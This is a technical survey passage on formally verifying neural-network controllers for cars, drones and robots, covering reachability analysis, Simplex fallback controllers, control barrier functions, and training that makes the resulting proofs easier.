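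A lidar reading, unlike a camera image, follows from the car's state by simple geometry. If a wall is at distance d and a ray meets it at an angle a from the perpendicular, the reading is d/cos a, so the analysis can include the sensor as a formula. But readings from rays almost parallel to a wall are very sensitive to the car's heading. For a wall 1 metre away, turning a ray from 77 to 78 degrees lengthens it from 4.45 to 4.81 metres, while turning it from 0 to 1 degree changes it by less than a millimetre. Near a corner, a ray could also hit one of several walls, and the tool has to follow each possibility separately. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

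The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide, and the proof had to show that it stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds. The verification tool, Verisig, could prove this only after Ivanov and colleagues had cut the strip into pieces 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres wide. With 21 rays, it verified seven of twelve networks, each of which took between 42 and 115 processor-hours. With 41 rays, verifying a piece took over three hours on average, and two of the 100 pieces were still unfinished after a day. No proof succeeded with 61 rays, and the car's lidar delivers 1,081. Only about a tenth of the computing time was spent on the network, and the rest on the motion of the car and the lidar formulas.

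Ivanov and colleagues then tested all twelve networks on the real car, in corridors with the same dimensions as those in the model. Each network drove ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered.

| Safe runs | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified networks | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five unverified networks | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

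The verified networks did hardly any better than the others. When a ray bounces off a metal surface, the lidar receives no echo, so the wall appears to have a gap. The lidar formula does not include such gaps, and one verified network crashed in all ten runs with the surfaces left uncovered. When the researchers removed five rays near the corner in simulation, only 24% of that network's runs remained safe. They could not train a network that tolerated such faults. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) later treated these reflections as adversarial noise.

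The width of the pieces was a better guide to how well a network drove than whether it passed verification. Five networks passed with pieces of 0.5 centimetres, and they drove safely in 45 of 50 runs with uncovered surfaces. Two others needed pieces of 0.2 centimetres and drove safely in only 2 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network which needs finer pieces reacts more strongly to small changes in its input. However, the two weak networks were trained with a different algorithm, and two networks that Verisig could not verify drove safely in eight of ten runs each.

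### A fallback controller and a rule for switching

The Simplex architecture makes it possible to use an unverified controller by adding a fallback controller and a rule for switching between the two. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the unverified controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, in service since 2014, detected the coming impact, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

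As with the Hamilton–Jacobi safety filter, retraining the network requires no new proof. But the switching rule has to act while the fallback controller can still keep the car safe. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that currently violate no limit from states that are safe. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no fallback controller could stop it in time.

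Let S be a set of states from which the fallback controller avoids every danger indefinitely. A sound rule allows the network's command only if every state the machine can reach during the next control period is free of collisions and every state it can reach at the end of that period lies in S. If the test fails, the fallback controller takes over at once, while the machine is still in S. The machine therefore stays safe for any number of periods, although each calculation covers only one.

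Engineers can compute S in advance, but a set simple enough to compute is often much smaller than it could be. A calculation during operation can extend it, because a state outside S is also recoverable if the fallback controller provably brings the machine safely into S. In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) proved that combining the two calculations keeps the machine safe. For an inverted pendulum with limited motor power, the usable region was 227% larger than with an earlier method.

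### A reachable set twenty times a second

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues applied the idea to the F1/10 in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. Every 0.05 seconds, the program computes where the car could be over the next second if the network's latest steering command stayed the same. If this reachable set touches a wall or an obstacle, the fallback controller takes over. The network regains control only after its commands pass 25 checks in a row, which prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

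The analysis uses only the command, a single number. It needs no bounds on the network or formula for the sensor, so the size of the network doesn't matter. One of the four learned controllers steered by camera and had 1.6 million parameters, far more than any network in the ARCH competition.

As in the platoon example, the program encloses the motion in boxes whose sides move over time. The first pass uses ten steps of 0.1 seconds. If time remains, the program starts again with steps half as long, which gives tighter boxes but doubles their number. Every completed pass yields a sound over-approximation, so the program can stop after any of them. This makes it an anytime algorithm.

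Before each new pass, the program estimates whether the pass will finish within the time limit, usually 25 milliseconds. On a laptop, it completed about five passes in 15 milliseconds on average. Five passes produce 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 = 310 boxes. A sixth would add 320 and take about as long as the first five together, which would exceed the limit, so the program leaves much of the time unused. On the car's own computer, a small Nvidia Jetson TX2, the average was 9 to 11 milliseconds. Many checks there ended early because the program abandons a pass as soon as a box touches an obstacle and restarts with shorter steps.

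Because the check ignores the network, the computed set does not predict where the car will go. The network chooses a new command every 0.05 seconds, so the assumption of a constant command is accurate only for the first twentieth of the horizon. At the entrance to a bend, for example, the car may still be going straight when the network is about to command a turn. The check then finds a collision with the outer wall that would never happen. Predicting later commands would require predicting later camera images, which is what made the analysis of TaxiNet so difficult.

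### Collisions with a fallback controller

Musau and colleagues counted 93 collisions in 1,440 simulated runs of up to a minute, with and without traffic cones on the track. Fifty-three of them happened at 1.5 metres per second with the two networks that had learned by imitation. The simulator's friction differed from the real car's, so a one-second horizon was sometimes too short for the car to stop. A longer horizon removed these collisions in later experiments.

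The real car completed 80 runs on a track without obstacles and never collided, but the learned controllers drove it only 9 to 26% of the time. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, whereas the simulated track was at least 2 metres wide, so holding a command constant would often have driven the car into a wall within a second. The lack of collisions is therefore stronger evidence about the fallback controller than about the networks.

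Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) added other cars to the simulated race in an extended version, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. They assumed that each car would keep its current speed and direction for the next second. The table shows how many of each controller's 60 runs ended in a collision.

| Main controller | On its own | With fallback controller |
|---|---|---|
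| Follows a fixed path | 34 | 0 |
| Camera network | 41 | 12 |
| Steers towards the largest gap | 6 | 10 |

The third controller did worse with the safety system. All ten collisions happened at the lowest speed, 0.5 metres per second, in two settings where it had never collided on its own. Musau and colleagues do not explain why. The fallback controller used the same gap-seeking method, limited to 0.3 metres per second, and stopped if an obstacle came within half a metre.

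Nobody had verified this fallback controller, so the sound switching rule described above did not apply. The program proved that the current command was safe for a second, but not that the fallback controller could keep the car safe afterwards. A fallback controller that only braked, with the steering held, would have been better justified. If the track had no moving obstacles and the car could stop within the second, it would stop on the stretch that the previous check had cleared, whereas gap-seeking steers the car away from that stretch.

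The extended study also measured the effect of uncertainty. The researchers let the constants in the car's equations vary within a range and repeated the experiment with a position estimate from the car's sensors instead of the exact position. The estimate consists of many guesses, all of which the program had to cover. Set size here means the total area of the boxes.

| Uncertainty in the constants | Network in charge, exact position | Set size | Network in charge, estimated position | Set size |
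|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 2.9 | 77% | 10 |
| 20% | 63% | 15 | 58% | 24 |
| 40% | 37% | 39 | 18% | 592 |
| 45% | 38% | 48 | 2% | 2,443 |

With both kinds of uncertainty, the reachable sets soon filled the track, and the fallback controller drove almost all the time. The check was still correct, but it was useless because the network rarely drove. For the real car, an engineer has to choose uncertainty limits wide enough to cover the differences between model and car that Ivanov and colleagues encountered, and the wider the limits, the less the network drives.

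### Every lawful movement of the other road users

In *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) let other road users do anything the traffic rules permit, because assuming that other cars keep their speed and direction is too optimistic for a road and allowing for every possible movement is too cautious.

Their method is a safety layer on top of whatever planner the car already has. In each cycle, it does the following:

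1. For every other road user, it computes the region that this person or vehicle could occupy at each moment of the next few seconds. The region depends on physical limits and on the traffic rules.
2. It takes the first part of the planner's intended path and searches for a fail-safe continuation from there, such as braking to a standstill in the lane.
3. If the first part and the continuation both avoid all the regions, the car may follow the intended path for that part. If not, it follows the fail-safe continuation from the previous cycle.

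The safety argument is an induction. The car begins with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre, for instance because it is parked. Suppose it has one at the start of some cycle. If the search succeeds, the car drives a verified stretch and has a new fail-safe manoeuvre at the end of it. If the search fails or takes too long, the car carries out the manoeuvre it already has. Either way, it remains safe, and the same reasoning applies to the next cycle. Each calculation covers only the next few seconds, but the guarantee has no time limit as long as the manoeuvre ends where the car can safely stay. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so its manoeuvre has to end in something it can continue, such as flying in a circle.

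Suppose two cars drive one behind the other at 50 kilometres per hour. The front car may lawfully brake at any moment, at up to 8 metres per second squared, and would then stop after 12.1 metres. The car behind plans to hold its speed for another 0.3 seconds, and its fail-safe manoeuvre then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It would travel 4.2 metres before braking and 16.1 while braking, or about 20.2 in total. The layer therefore accepts the plan only if the gap is larger than about 8.2 metres. If the gap is smaller, the car starts the braking manoeuvre it verified in the previous cycle. If the front car has not braked, the gap grows again, and the layer soon accepts a new plan.

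Pek and colleagues tested the method on critical situations they had recorded in real city traffic. The car carried out only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other road users. This tests the safety layer hard, because such a planner keeps proposing paths that lead to a collision, but it does not measure how smoothly the car would drive. A planner that used reachable sets to choose its paths would have fewer of them rejected.

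Drivers also break traffic rules, and the computed regions then no longer contain all their movements. Pek and colleagues therefore claim only what they call legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the rules. When a road user visibly breaks a rule, the analysis can stop assuming that they will follow it. For example, if a pedestrian steps onto the road, the analysis can enlarge their region from the next cycle on to include walking across. This helps only if the car still has room to react, and a driver who suddenly crosses the centre line may leave it no safe manoeuvre.

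Legal safety also depends on the car's perception. Each region starts from a measured position and speed, so the analysis needs limits on the measurement errors, such as the conformal bounds used for the taxiing aircraft. The analysis computes no region for a cyclist the sensors miss. The layer has to assume that somebody could emerge at any permitted speed from an area hidden behind a parked van.

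### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex and the fail-safe layer either accept a command or replace it entirely. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. The controller has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the state is to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach it, and at the edge h may not decrease at all.

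For example, suppose a robot can change its speed instantly and has to stay at least 1 metre from a wall. Let h be the distance to the wall minus 1 metre, and let α be 0.5 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 5 metres from the wall, but at no more than 0.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away. If the network outputs a command of 1 metre per second, the filter leaves it unchanged at 5 metres and halves it at 2 metres. In general, the filter selects the permitted command closest to the network's. For many vehicles, finding that command is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve in well under a millisecond if it is small.

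A real vehicle has limited brakes, so there may be no command that satisfies the condition. Backup control barrier functions avoid this problem. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, define them with a fallback controller and a small backup set that this controller never leaves. Let φ(τ, x) be the state that the fallback controller would reach from x after τ seconds, and let h_b be positive inside the backup set. The vehicle may then use every state x for which

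h(φ(τ, x)) ≥ 0 for all τ from 0 to T, and h_b(φ(T, x)) ≥ 0.

From each of these states, the fallback controller brings the vehicle safely into the backup set within T seconds. The filter can therefore always permit at least one command, the one the fallback controller would give. The filter repeats the induction for the road car at every instant, but it intervenes gradually as the vehicle approaches the limit of what the fallback controller can handle.

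For a car driving towards a wall, the fallback controller could brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the backup set could consist of all states in which the car is stationary. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. With a horizon of T = 2 seconds, it may drive at this speed if the wall is at least 10 metres away. With T = 1.5 seconds, it could not drive faster than 7.5 metres per second even on an empty road, because at higher speeds it could not stop within the horizon.

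A larger backup set removes some of this caution. In *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) start from a small backup set and, before operation, search for a larger set and a controller that steers the system from there into the small one. They express the conditions using polynomials that are sums of squares and so never negative. Under additional conditions, the larger set becomes the new backup set. The method requires equations of motion that are polynomial or approximated by polynomials, and its step-by-step search may miss the largest possible set.

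### Two drones and a box with 1,024 corners

Wind and other disturbances turn the single predicted path φ into a reachable set, which the drone has to recompute for every command. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2021), in *Safety from in-the-loop reachability for cyber-physical systems*, computed this set with the embedding system from the platoon example. Two drones, with ten state variables between them, fly in a vertical plane. Their displacement from each other should stay within 0.25 metres of a chosen value, which is 1 metre horizontally and 1 metre vertically. The main controller sends both drones to the same point, where they would collide.

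At each update, the program simulates the embedding system over 5 seconds with the fallback controller, which steers the drones back to the chosen displacement. The drones are recoverable if one of the resulting boxes lies entirely inside the backup set and no earlier box touches the unsafe region. The backup set is an ellipsoid, so a box lies inside it if all its corners do. A ten-dimensional box has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners.

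The filter's condition involves the rate of change of h, so the program also computes, in the same simulation, how the boxes would change if the drones moved slightly. In tests with simulated drones, both calculations together took between 4.7 and 5.6 milliseconds on a physical Jetson Nano, a small single-board computer, and the quadratic program with its 132 constraints took 0.3 to 0.9 milliseconds. Most of the computation went into evaluating the corners. The program could update the commands up to 100 times a second, and the drones did not collide.

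To run fast enough, the program checks only six moments within the 5 seconds, and it uses single-precision numbers and simple time steps without bounding their errors. The guarantee strictly requires the condition to hold at every moment. Chun and colleagues describe the same compromise of checking only selected moments for backup barrier functions in general, where engineers assume that these moments are close enough together. The number of corners also limits the size of the system, because it doubles with each additional state variable. Twenty variables would give more than a million corners, although the embedding system itself would still be easy to simulate.

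Llanes and Coogan released software for this method in *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*. The software is meant to supervise a controller, even one that is still learning.

### Learning the disturbance in flight

The fallback manoeuvre is safe only if the real vehicle responds as predicted. Suppose the model's velocity may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres per second, and differences between two paths can grow at a rate of L = 1 per second. After τ seconds, the real path is at most 0.1 · (e^τ − 1) metres from the predicted one, which is 0.17 metres after one second, 1.9 after three and 14.7 after five. A filter that adds this margin to every obstacle would leave a drone little room to fly.

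Daş and colleagues reduce the margin during operation. They assume that the error comes from a few unknown constants, such as a wrong mass or drag coefficient, and that engineers know an upper and a lower limit for each. While the vehicle moves, an estimator compares its commands with its measured motion. For one type of estimator, the limit on the remaining error of each constant is

ρ(t) = ρ(0) · exp(−γ ∫ χ² ds),

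where γ is a chosen learning rate and χ depends on how informative the motion has been. The limit never increases, and it shrinks when the vehicle moves in ways that distinguish the effects of the different constants. If χ stays at zero, the limit stays at its initial value. The filter uses the current estimate to predict the fallback path and the current limit to compute the margin.

The resulting proof covers all values within the initial limits. Daş and colleagues demonstrate the method on a quadrotor that moves in a plane. The fallback controller must already work for all these values before the learning starts. The constants must also stay the same. If a drone picks up a parcel in flight, its mass changes, and the true value may then fall outside the old limit.

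A disturbance that varies from place to place, such as the airflow near a wall, can't be described by a few constants. A Gaussian process can learn it from measurements, giving an estimate and a standard deviation at each point. The standard deviation is small near previous measurements and large far from them. The reachability analysis can then allow for any disturbance within a few standard deviations of the estimate, so the reachable sets become tighter where the drone has already flown and stay wide elsewhere. But the limits on the disturbance hold only with a certain probability, and only if the assumptions about how smoothly the airflow varies are correct. Gusts that change from one minute to the next need a separate allowance.

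### When the computation is late

At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds. A check therefore has to start from the state the car will be in when the new command takes effect, rather than from its last measured state. If the check finishes late, its result applies to a moment that has already passed.

If a check misses its deadline, the vehicle remains safe as long as it treats the missing answer as a rejection and continues with the last verified manoeuvre. At worst, it brakes or turns away unnecessarily. It remains safe even after several missed deadlines in a row, because that manoeuvre ends in a state the vehicle can maintain. The manoeuvre must already be stored when the deadline passes, and it must run even if the computer that performs the checks has stopped responding. If the vehicle instead applies the new command without waiting, the induction breaks,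 because nobody has shown that a fail-safe manoeuvre still exists afterwards.

An anytime algorithm can still answer late, though rarely, because its first pass takes some time and other programs may delay it. On the racing car, which ran ordinary Linux, up to 0.07% of the checks exceeded the budget of 25 milliseconds, or about one every 70 seconds. With a budget of 10 milliseconds, up to 1.7% did. A check that exceeded its budget could still finish before the next command, which was due after 50 milliseconds. The longest check in a run took between 24 and 32 milliseconds on average, but in some settings it varied so much that individual checks probably took close to 50 milliseconds or longer.

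Measurements of this kind cannot establish an upper limit on run time. The 80 runs on the real car contained about 96,000 checks, while Hobbs and colleagues cite a requirement in commercial aviation that a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, instead fix the number of calculation steps in advance to derive the longest possible run time for a given processor. Their program then adjusts its precision to the time left before the deadline. The lowest limit they obtained on a small Infineon microprocessor was 32.9 milliseconds. That would fit between two commands of the racing car, but not between the drones' updates, which are 10 milliseconds apart.

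## Reachable sets inside training and planning

In most of the earlier cases, the verification tool receives a finished network whose developers chose the weights for good performance. A benchmark in the 2026 ARCH competition tests how much easier the proof becomes if training takes it into account.

In this navigation task, a robot starts at rest near the point (3, 3) and must be within 0.5 of the origin in both coordinates after 6 seconds. A square obstacle, between 1 and 2 in both coordinates, blocks the direct route. The state consists of two position coordinates, heading and speed, and a network sets the turn rate and the acceleration every 0.2 seconds. Each starting coordinate may differ from 3 by up to 0.1. The benchmark has two controllers of the same size, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual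 states. For the second, the developers used whole sets of states in each update. Sasaki and colleagues report the following results:

| Tool | Controller trained on points | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 640 pieces, 135 s | 25 pieces, 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 8 s |
| immrax | no proof reported | 225 pieces, 33 s |

The robot, task and network sizes are the same, so the difference comes from the weights. CORA could prove the first controller safe only by repeatedly splitting sets. immrax again treats the network as reacting continuously, so its proof applies to a slightly different system.

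### Penalizing the size of the output set

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, developed the method for networks that classify inputs such as images. Ordinary training passes one input through the network, compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts the weights. Set-based training passes a box of inputs through the network, with every input value allowed to vary by up to ε. The result is a zonotope that contains all possible outputs. The training loss has two parts:

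loss = (1 − τ) · (ordinary loss at the zonotope's centre) + (τ/ε) · (size of the zonotope).

The first part rewards correct answers, the second rewards outputs that stay close together, and τ sets the balance between them. The exact volume of a zonotope takes too long to compute, so the second part measures the output set's size as the square root of the sum of all squared generator entries, divided by the number of outputs. Each point in the output set has its own gradient, which moves it towards the centre while the centre moves towards the correct answer.

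A smaller set also reduces the error that a verification tool adds. A ReLU whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0 adds an error band of height |l|u/(u − l), which is 0.375 for a range from −0.5 to 1.5. If training halves this range around the same midpoint, it runs from 0 to 1, so the neuron is always active and adds no error. In a control loop, the benefit carries over to later periods, because a narrower set of commands leads to a narrower set of states, which narrows the input range of every neuron. The navigation task has 30 control periods, so even a modest improvement per period can determine whether a tool has to split the initial set.

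Other methods of training robust networks help less with proofs. Adversarial training searches for one harmful input at a time and trains the network to withstand it. According to Koller and colleagues, such networks resist attacks well but remain hard to verify because the computed output sets are still large. Interval bound propagation trains against the worst output within plain upper and lower limits. These limits can be so loose that the network is trained against outputs it could never produce, which lowers its accuracy.

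### From classifiers to controllers

In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct command. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a standard method with two networks. The actor chooses a command, and the critic estimates the total future reward. Training changes the actor's weights in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. The set-based version surrounds each state with a box of radius ε, computes the zonotope of commands that the actor could give there, and, for a single command variable, changes the weights to increase

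(critic's estimate at the centre) − (η/ε) · ln(width of the command set),

where η sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the logarithm, halving the width earns the same bonus whether the set is large or small. A second version also passes the set through the critic.

Wendl and colleagues used four tools to test the result on their own version of the navigation task. All four verified the set-trained controller, but only CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the ordinary one. The choice of tool matters even for a network that is easy to verify. CORA took 2 seconds to verify the set-trained controller, while NNV, which did not take part in the 2026 competition, took 1,903 seconds.

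They also computed a guaranteed minimum for the total reward under bounded errors in the measured state. Set-based training produced controllers that CORA could verify for errors up to 9 times larger than with the other methods. Adversarially trained controllers did well against the attacks they had trained on, but their guaranteed reward was no better than that of ordinarily trained controllers. This measure depends on the size of CORA's sets, so it favours networks that suit zonotopes. The success of other tools, including some that do not use zonotopes, suggests that the controllers really are less sensitive.

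For the navigation task, ten training episodes took 4.4 seconds when only the actor used sets, compared with 2.4 for ordinary training and 12.4 when both networks used sets. Over 2,000 episodes, the actor-only version adds about 400 seconds, roughly the time CORA saves in a single proof. The saving recurs whenever engineers verify the controller again, for example with a different initial set. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the actor-only version took nearly eight times as long as ordinary training. No existing tool can compute reachable sets for that robot, so only simulated attacks could test whether the training had helped.

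The penalty makes a proof more likely to succeed, but the proof is still needed. Wendl and colleagues state that their training does not guarantee a robust controller.

### Training a controller to stay inside a polytope

In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024) choose a polytope (a region with flat sides) and train the network to make it invariant. No run starting inside it can ever leave, so the guarantee does not end after 6 seconds.

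For many machines, a box cannot be invariant under any controller. Suppose a force u moves a body of mass 1 with position x₁ and velocity x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₂
dx₂/dt = u

In a box where both variables lie between −1 and 1, the position at the corner (1, 1) increases at a rate of 1 whatever the force, so the body leaves the box. Adding the condition that x₁ + x₂ also stays between −1 and 1 cuts off this corner and the opposite one. With the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, the remaining region is invariant:

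| Side | Other variable on this side | Highest outward speed |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | x₂ between −1 and 0 | 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | x₁ between −1 and 0 | −1 |
| x₁ + x₂ = 1 | x₁ between 0 and 1 | −2 |

The three opposite sides give the same values by symmetry. No outward speed is positive, so no run can cross a side.

If the controller is a network, the program bounds these speeds using CROWN and an embedding system with an extra variable for each slanted direction. The bounds depend on how the program writes the equations, since it can treat x₁ + x₂ as a sum of two variables or as a single variable. On the third side, one form gives a bound of −4/3 and another gives the exact −2. The program therefore adjusts the form of the equations along with the weights during training, which Harapanahalli and Coogan found crucial in practice.

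Let rᵢ be the computed bound on the outward speed at side i. The training loss is

L = L_data + λ · Σᵢ max(0, rᵢ + ε),

where L_data is the ordinary training loss, λ is a weight and ε is a small margin. A side adds nothing to the loss once all states on it move inwards at a speed of at least ε, so training can then concentrate on performance. If no rᵢ is positive, the polytope is proved invariant for every disturbance within the assumed limits. This check takes one evaluation of the embedding system, so the program can repeat it at every training step.

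The first test was a segway with three state variables and an uncertainty of 2% in each of eleven physical constants. Training took 11 seconds after 139 seconds of preparation. FI-ODE, an earlier method that checks samples along the edge of the set, took 2,758 seconds. But FI-ODE's invariant set had about 100 times the volume, equivalent to being nearly five times as wide in each of three dimensions. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect this is because FI-ODE can shape its set during training, whereas they fix the polytope in advance.

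The second test was a platoon in which every vehicle uses a network, unlike in the earlier example. The vehicles share one network with three hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each, and a disturbance can change each vehicle's acceleration by up to 10%. Each vehicle has two state variables, and its slanted direction adds a third.

| Vehicles | State variables | Training steps | Time per step (ms) | Total training time (s) | Preparation (s) |
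|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 724 | 9.5 | 7 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 725 | 80 | 58 | 64 |
| 16 | 32 | 807 | 211 | 170 | 128 |
| 22 | 44 | 890 | 458 | 408 | 264 |
| 28 | 56 | 1,267 | 821 | 1,040 | 478 |

With seven times as many vehicles, each training step took about 86 times as long, so the time per step grew somewhat faster than the square of the number of vehicles. This is far slower than the exponential growth of methods that divide the state space or sample the edge of a set. But L_data was zero in this test, so the network only had to keep the vehicles inside the polytope. The experiment does not show how well they would also follow a route or save fuel.

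### Taylor models of fixed size

Training and planning require many reachable sets and their derivatives, which measure how a set would change if a weight or a planned action changed slightly. immrax computes both quickly, but its boxes are loose. Tools based on Taylor models compute tighter sets, but were designed mainly for verification before operation. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, which adapts Taylor models for use in training and planning.

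The obstacle is the polynomial in an ordinary Taylor model, whose number of terms varies and grows rapidly with the dimension. A graphics processor works best on large arrays whose size is known before the program starts, because it can then apply the same operation to all entries at once. DiffReach therefore keeps only the linear part of the polynomial:

x = c + Az + e, with e in an interval I.

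For n state variables, z has n + 1 entries, one of them for time, so A always has n(n + 1) entries. That is 156 numbers for twelve variables and 5,256 for 72. A second version adds products of time with the other entries of z, such as the second term in the quadrotor's altitude, 0.4s₃ + 0.4s₆t. Including every second-degree term would take 194,472 numbers for 72 variables. DiffReach puts all remaining curvature into the interval I, which is acceptable as long as the sets are small and the time steps short.

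CROWN bounds the network between two linear functions, which usually have different slopes. DiffReach requires both to have the same slope:

Wx + b₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ Wx + b₂.

The network's output is then Wx plus a number between b₁ and b₂, which is again a linear Taylor model. Requiring a common slope can make the bounds looser, but it lets the program handle the network and the equations of motion in the same form. The program also passes the Taylor model to CROWN without first enclosing it in a box, by treating the formula c + Az + e as an additional first layer of the network, with z and e as the inputs. Shen and Chou write that earlier tools, including CROWN-Reach, typically convert the set to a box at this point and so lose the relationships between the state variables. But CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with its Taylor models afterwards, so its loss comes from computing those bounds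 over a larger region than necessary.

### Speed and tightness

Shen and Chou first compared DiffReach with two other programs, each on 128 random initial sets over ten steps. In one test, a network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons predicted the next state. Applying CROWN to all the steps jointly gave slightly tighter sets than DiffReach but took about 100 times as long. In the other test, which used a quadrotor's equations of motion, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but its sets were much looser. Up to 95% of them became infinite because the numbers grew too large for the computer, and splitting each initial set into 64 pieces did not make them tight. The test used immrax's boxes, not the newer sets with turning sides.

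DiffReach can also tighten the sets it computes. In one example, computing a set with a volume of 92 took 2 milliseconds. Splitting the input into eight pieces reduced the volume to 28 and took 5 milliseconds, while 20 steps of refinement using derivatives reduced it to 18 and took 108 milliseconds.

The largest test used a swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables. The drones fly in six directions while a spring-like force pulls each towards the centre. Their initial positions and velocities are uncertain by 0.05, and the analysis covers 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. The computation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor with twelve variables. The matrix A has 34 times as many entries for the swarm, but the graphics processor handles most of them in parallel.

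The computed sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as those from 100,000 simulated runs. The real excess is probably smaller, because simulated runs never completely fill the true reachable set. The competition's quadrotor benchmark has eight times the initial uncertainty and a horizon of 5 seconds instead of 2, and it requires the drone to end up in a narrow altitude band. The computation times reported here therefore do not mean that DiffReach would solve that benchmark in a fraction of a second.

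A planar robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder, because an error in one joint moves every joint beyond it. The speed of each joint was uncertain by 0.1 radians per second, and the analysis covered one second. The table shows the widths of the set of possible positions of the arm's tip.

| Method | Width in x | Width in y | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulated runs | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 |
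| DiffReach, no splitting | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| DiffReach, 64 pieces | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| DiffReach, 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

Even with 512 pieces, the computed set is about one and a half times as wide as the simulated one. Halving the range of each of the ten joint speeds would produce 1,024 pieces, so splitting soon becomes impractical here too.

### Training the controller and the model

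Shen and Chou use these sets in training for two tasks, flying a quadrotor and pushing a T-shaped block across a table with a robot. The loss combines the ordinary error with a penalty on the reachable sets:

L = L_error + λ · (average of ln(1 + V)),

where V is the sum of the set's widths over all state variables and all time steps. An untrained network can produce enormous sets over a long horizon, and the logarithm keeps them from dominating the training. The program also starts with a horizon of a single step and lengthens it gradually, while shrinking the initial set from a larger size to the desired one.

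In both tasks, the networks' ordinary performance declined only slightly, and the reachable sets became much tighter. This benefit faded over long horizons. The next table shows the typical volume of the quadrotor's computed sets relative to the volume from simulated runs, as the horizon grows to five times its original length.

| Network | Original horizon | 3 times as long | 5 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
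| Model that predicts the next state | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Controller in continuous time | 1.9 | 3.8 | 18.6 |
| Controller in continuous time, 8 pieces | 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

The figures for the controller exclude runs in which the computed set became infinite, which were 42% of the long runs without splitting and 24% with splitting. The table therefore makes the controller's results look better than they were. The growth came from overapproximation in the computed sets, since the simulated drones did not diverge.

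Most of the methods in this report assume that the equations of motion are known. Shen and Chou also apply the penalty to networks that learn those equations from data. Penalising a controller's reachable sets changes how the machine moves, but penalising a learned model's sets changes only the description of the machine. Suppose a robot really follows x⁺ = x + u, and its position is uncertain by 0.1. With a fixed plan, this uncertainty never shrinks. A model trained to favour small sets might learn x⁺ = 0.9x + u, and after ten steps it would predict an uncertainty of only 0.035. The computed set would be correct for the model but far too small for the robot.

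The ordinary prediction error in the loss discourages this, and Shen and Chou found that the sets closely matched runs of the true simulated system. But the guarantee covers only the learned model. Extending it to the real system would require a bound on the model's error, for example from conformal prediction. For the block, this error is likely to be largest at the moment of contact, when the motion changes abruptly, and Shen and Chou name contact as a remaining challenge.

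### Choosing a plan by its reachable set

The planner uses model predictive control, in which a robot repeatedly plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first few actions and plans again. Each time, the program generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and scores it. DiffReach adds the reachable set to the score:

score = Σ (cost of each step) + C · max(0, −G),

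where G is the safety margin of the reachable set and is negative if part of the set is unsafe. The lowest score wins. Suppose one route costs 10 and passes 0.1 metres from an obstacle, and another costs 12 and passes at 0.3 metres. An ordinary planner chooses the first. If the robot's position is uncertain by 0.2 metres, the reachable set on the first route overlaps the obstacle by 0.1 metres. With C = 100, its score rises to 20, and the planner chooses the second. The program can then use derivatives to adjust the actions in the best candidate and shrink its reachable set further.

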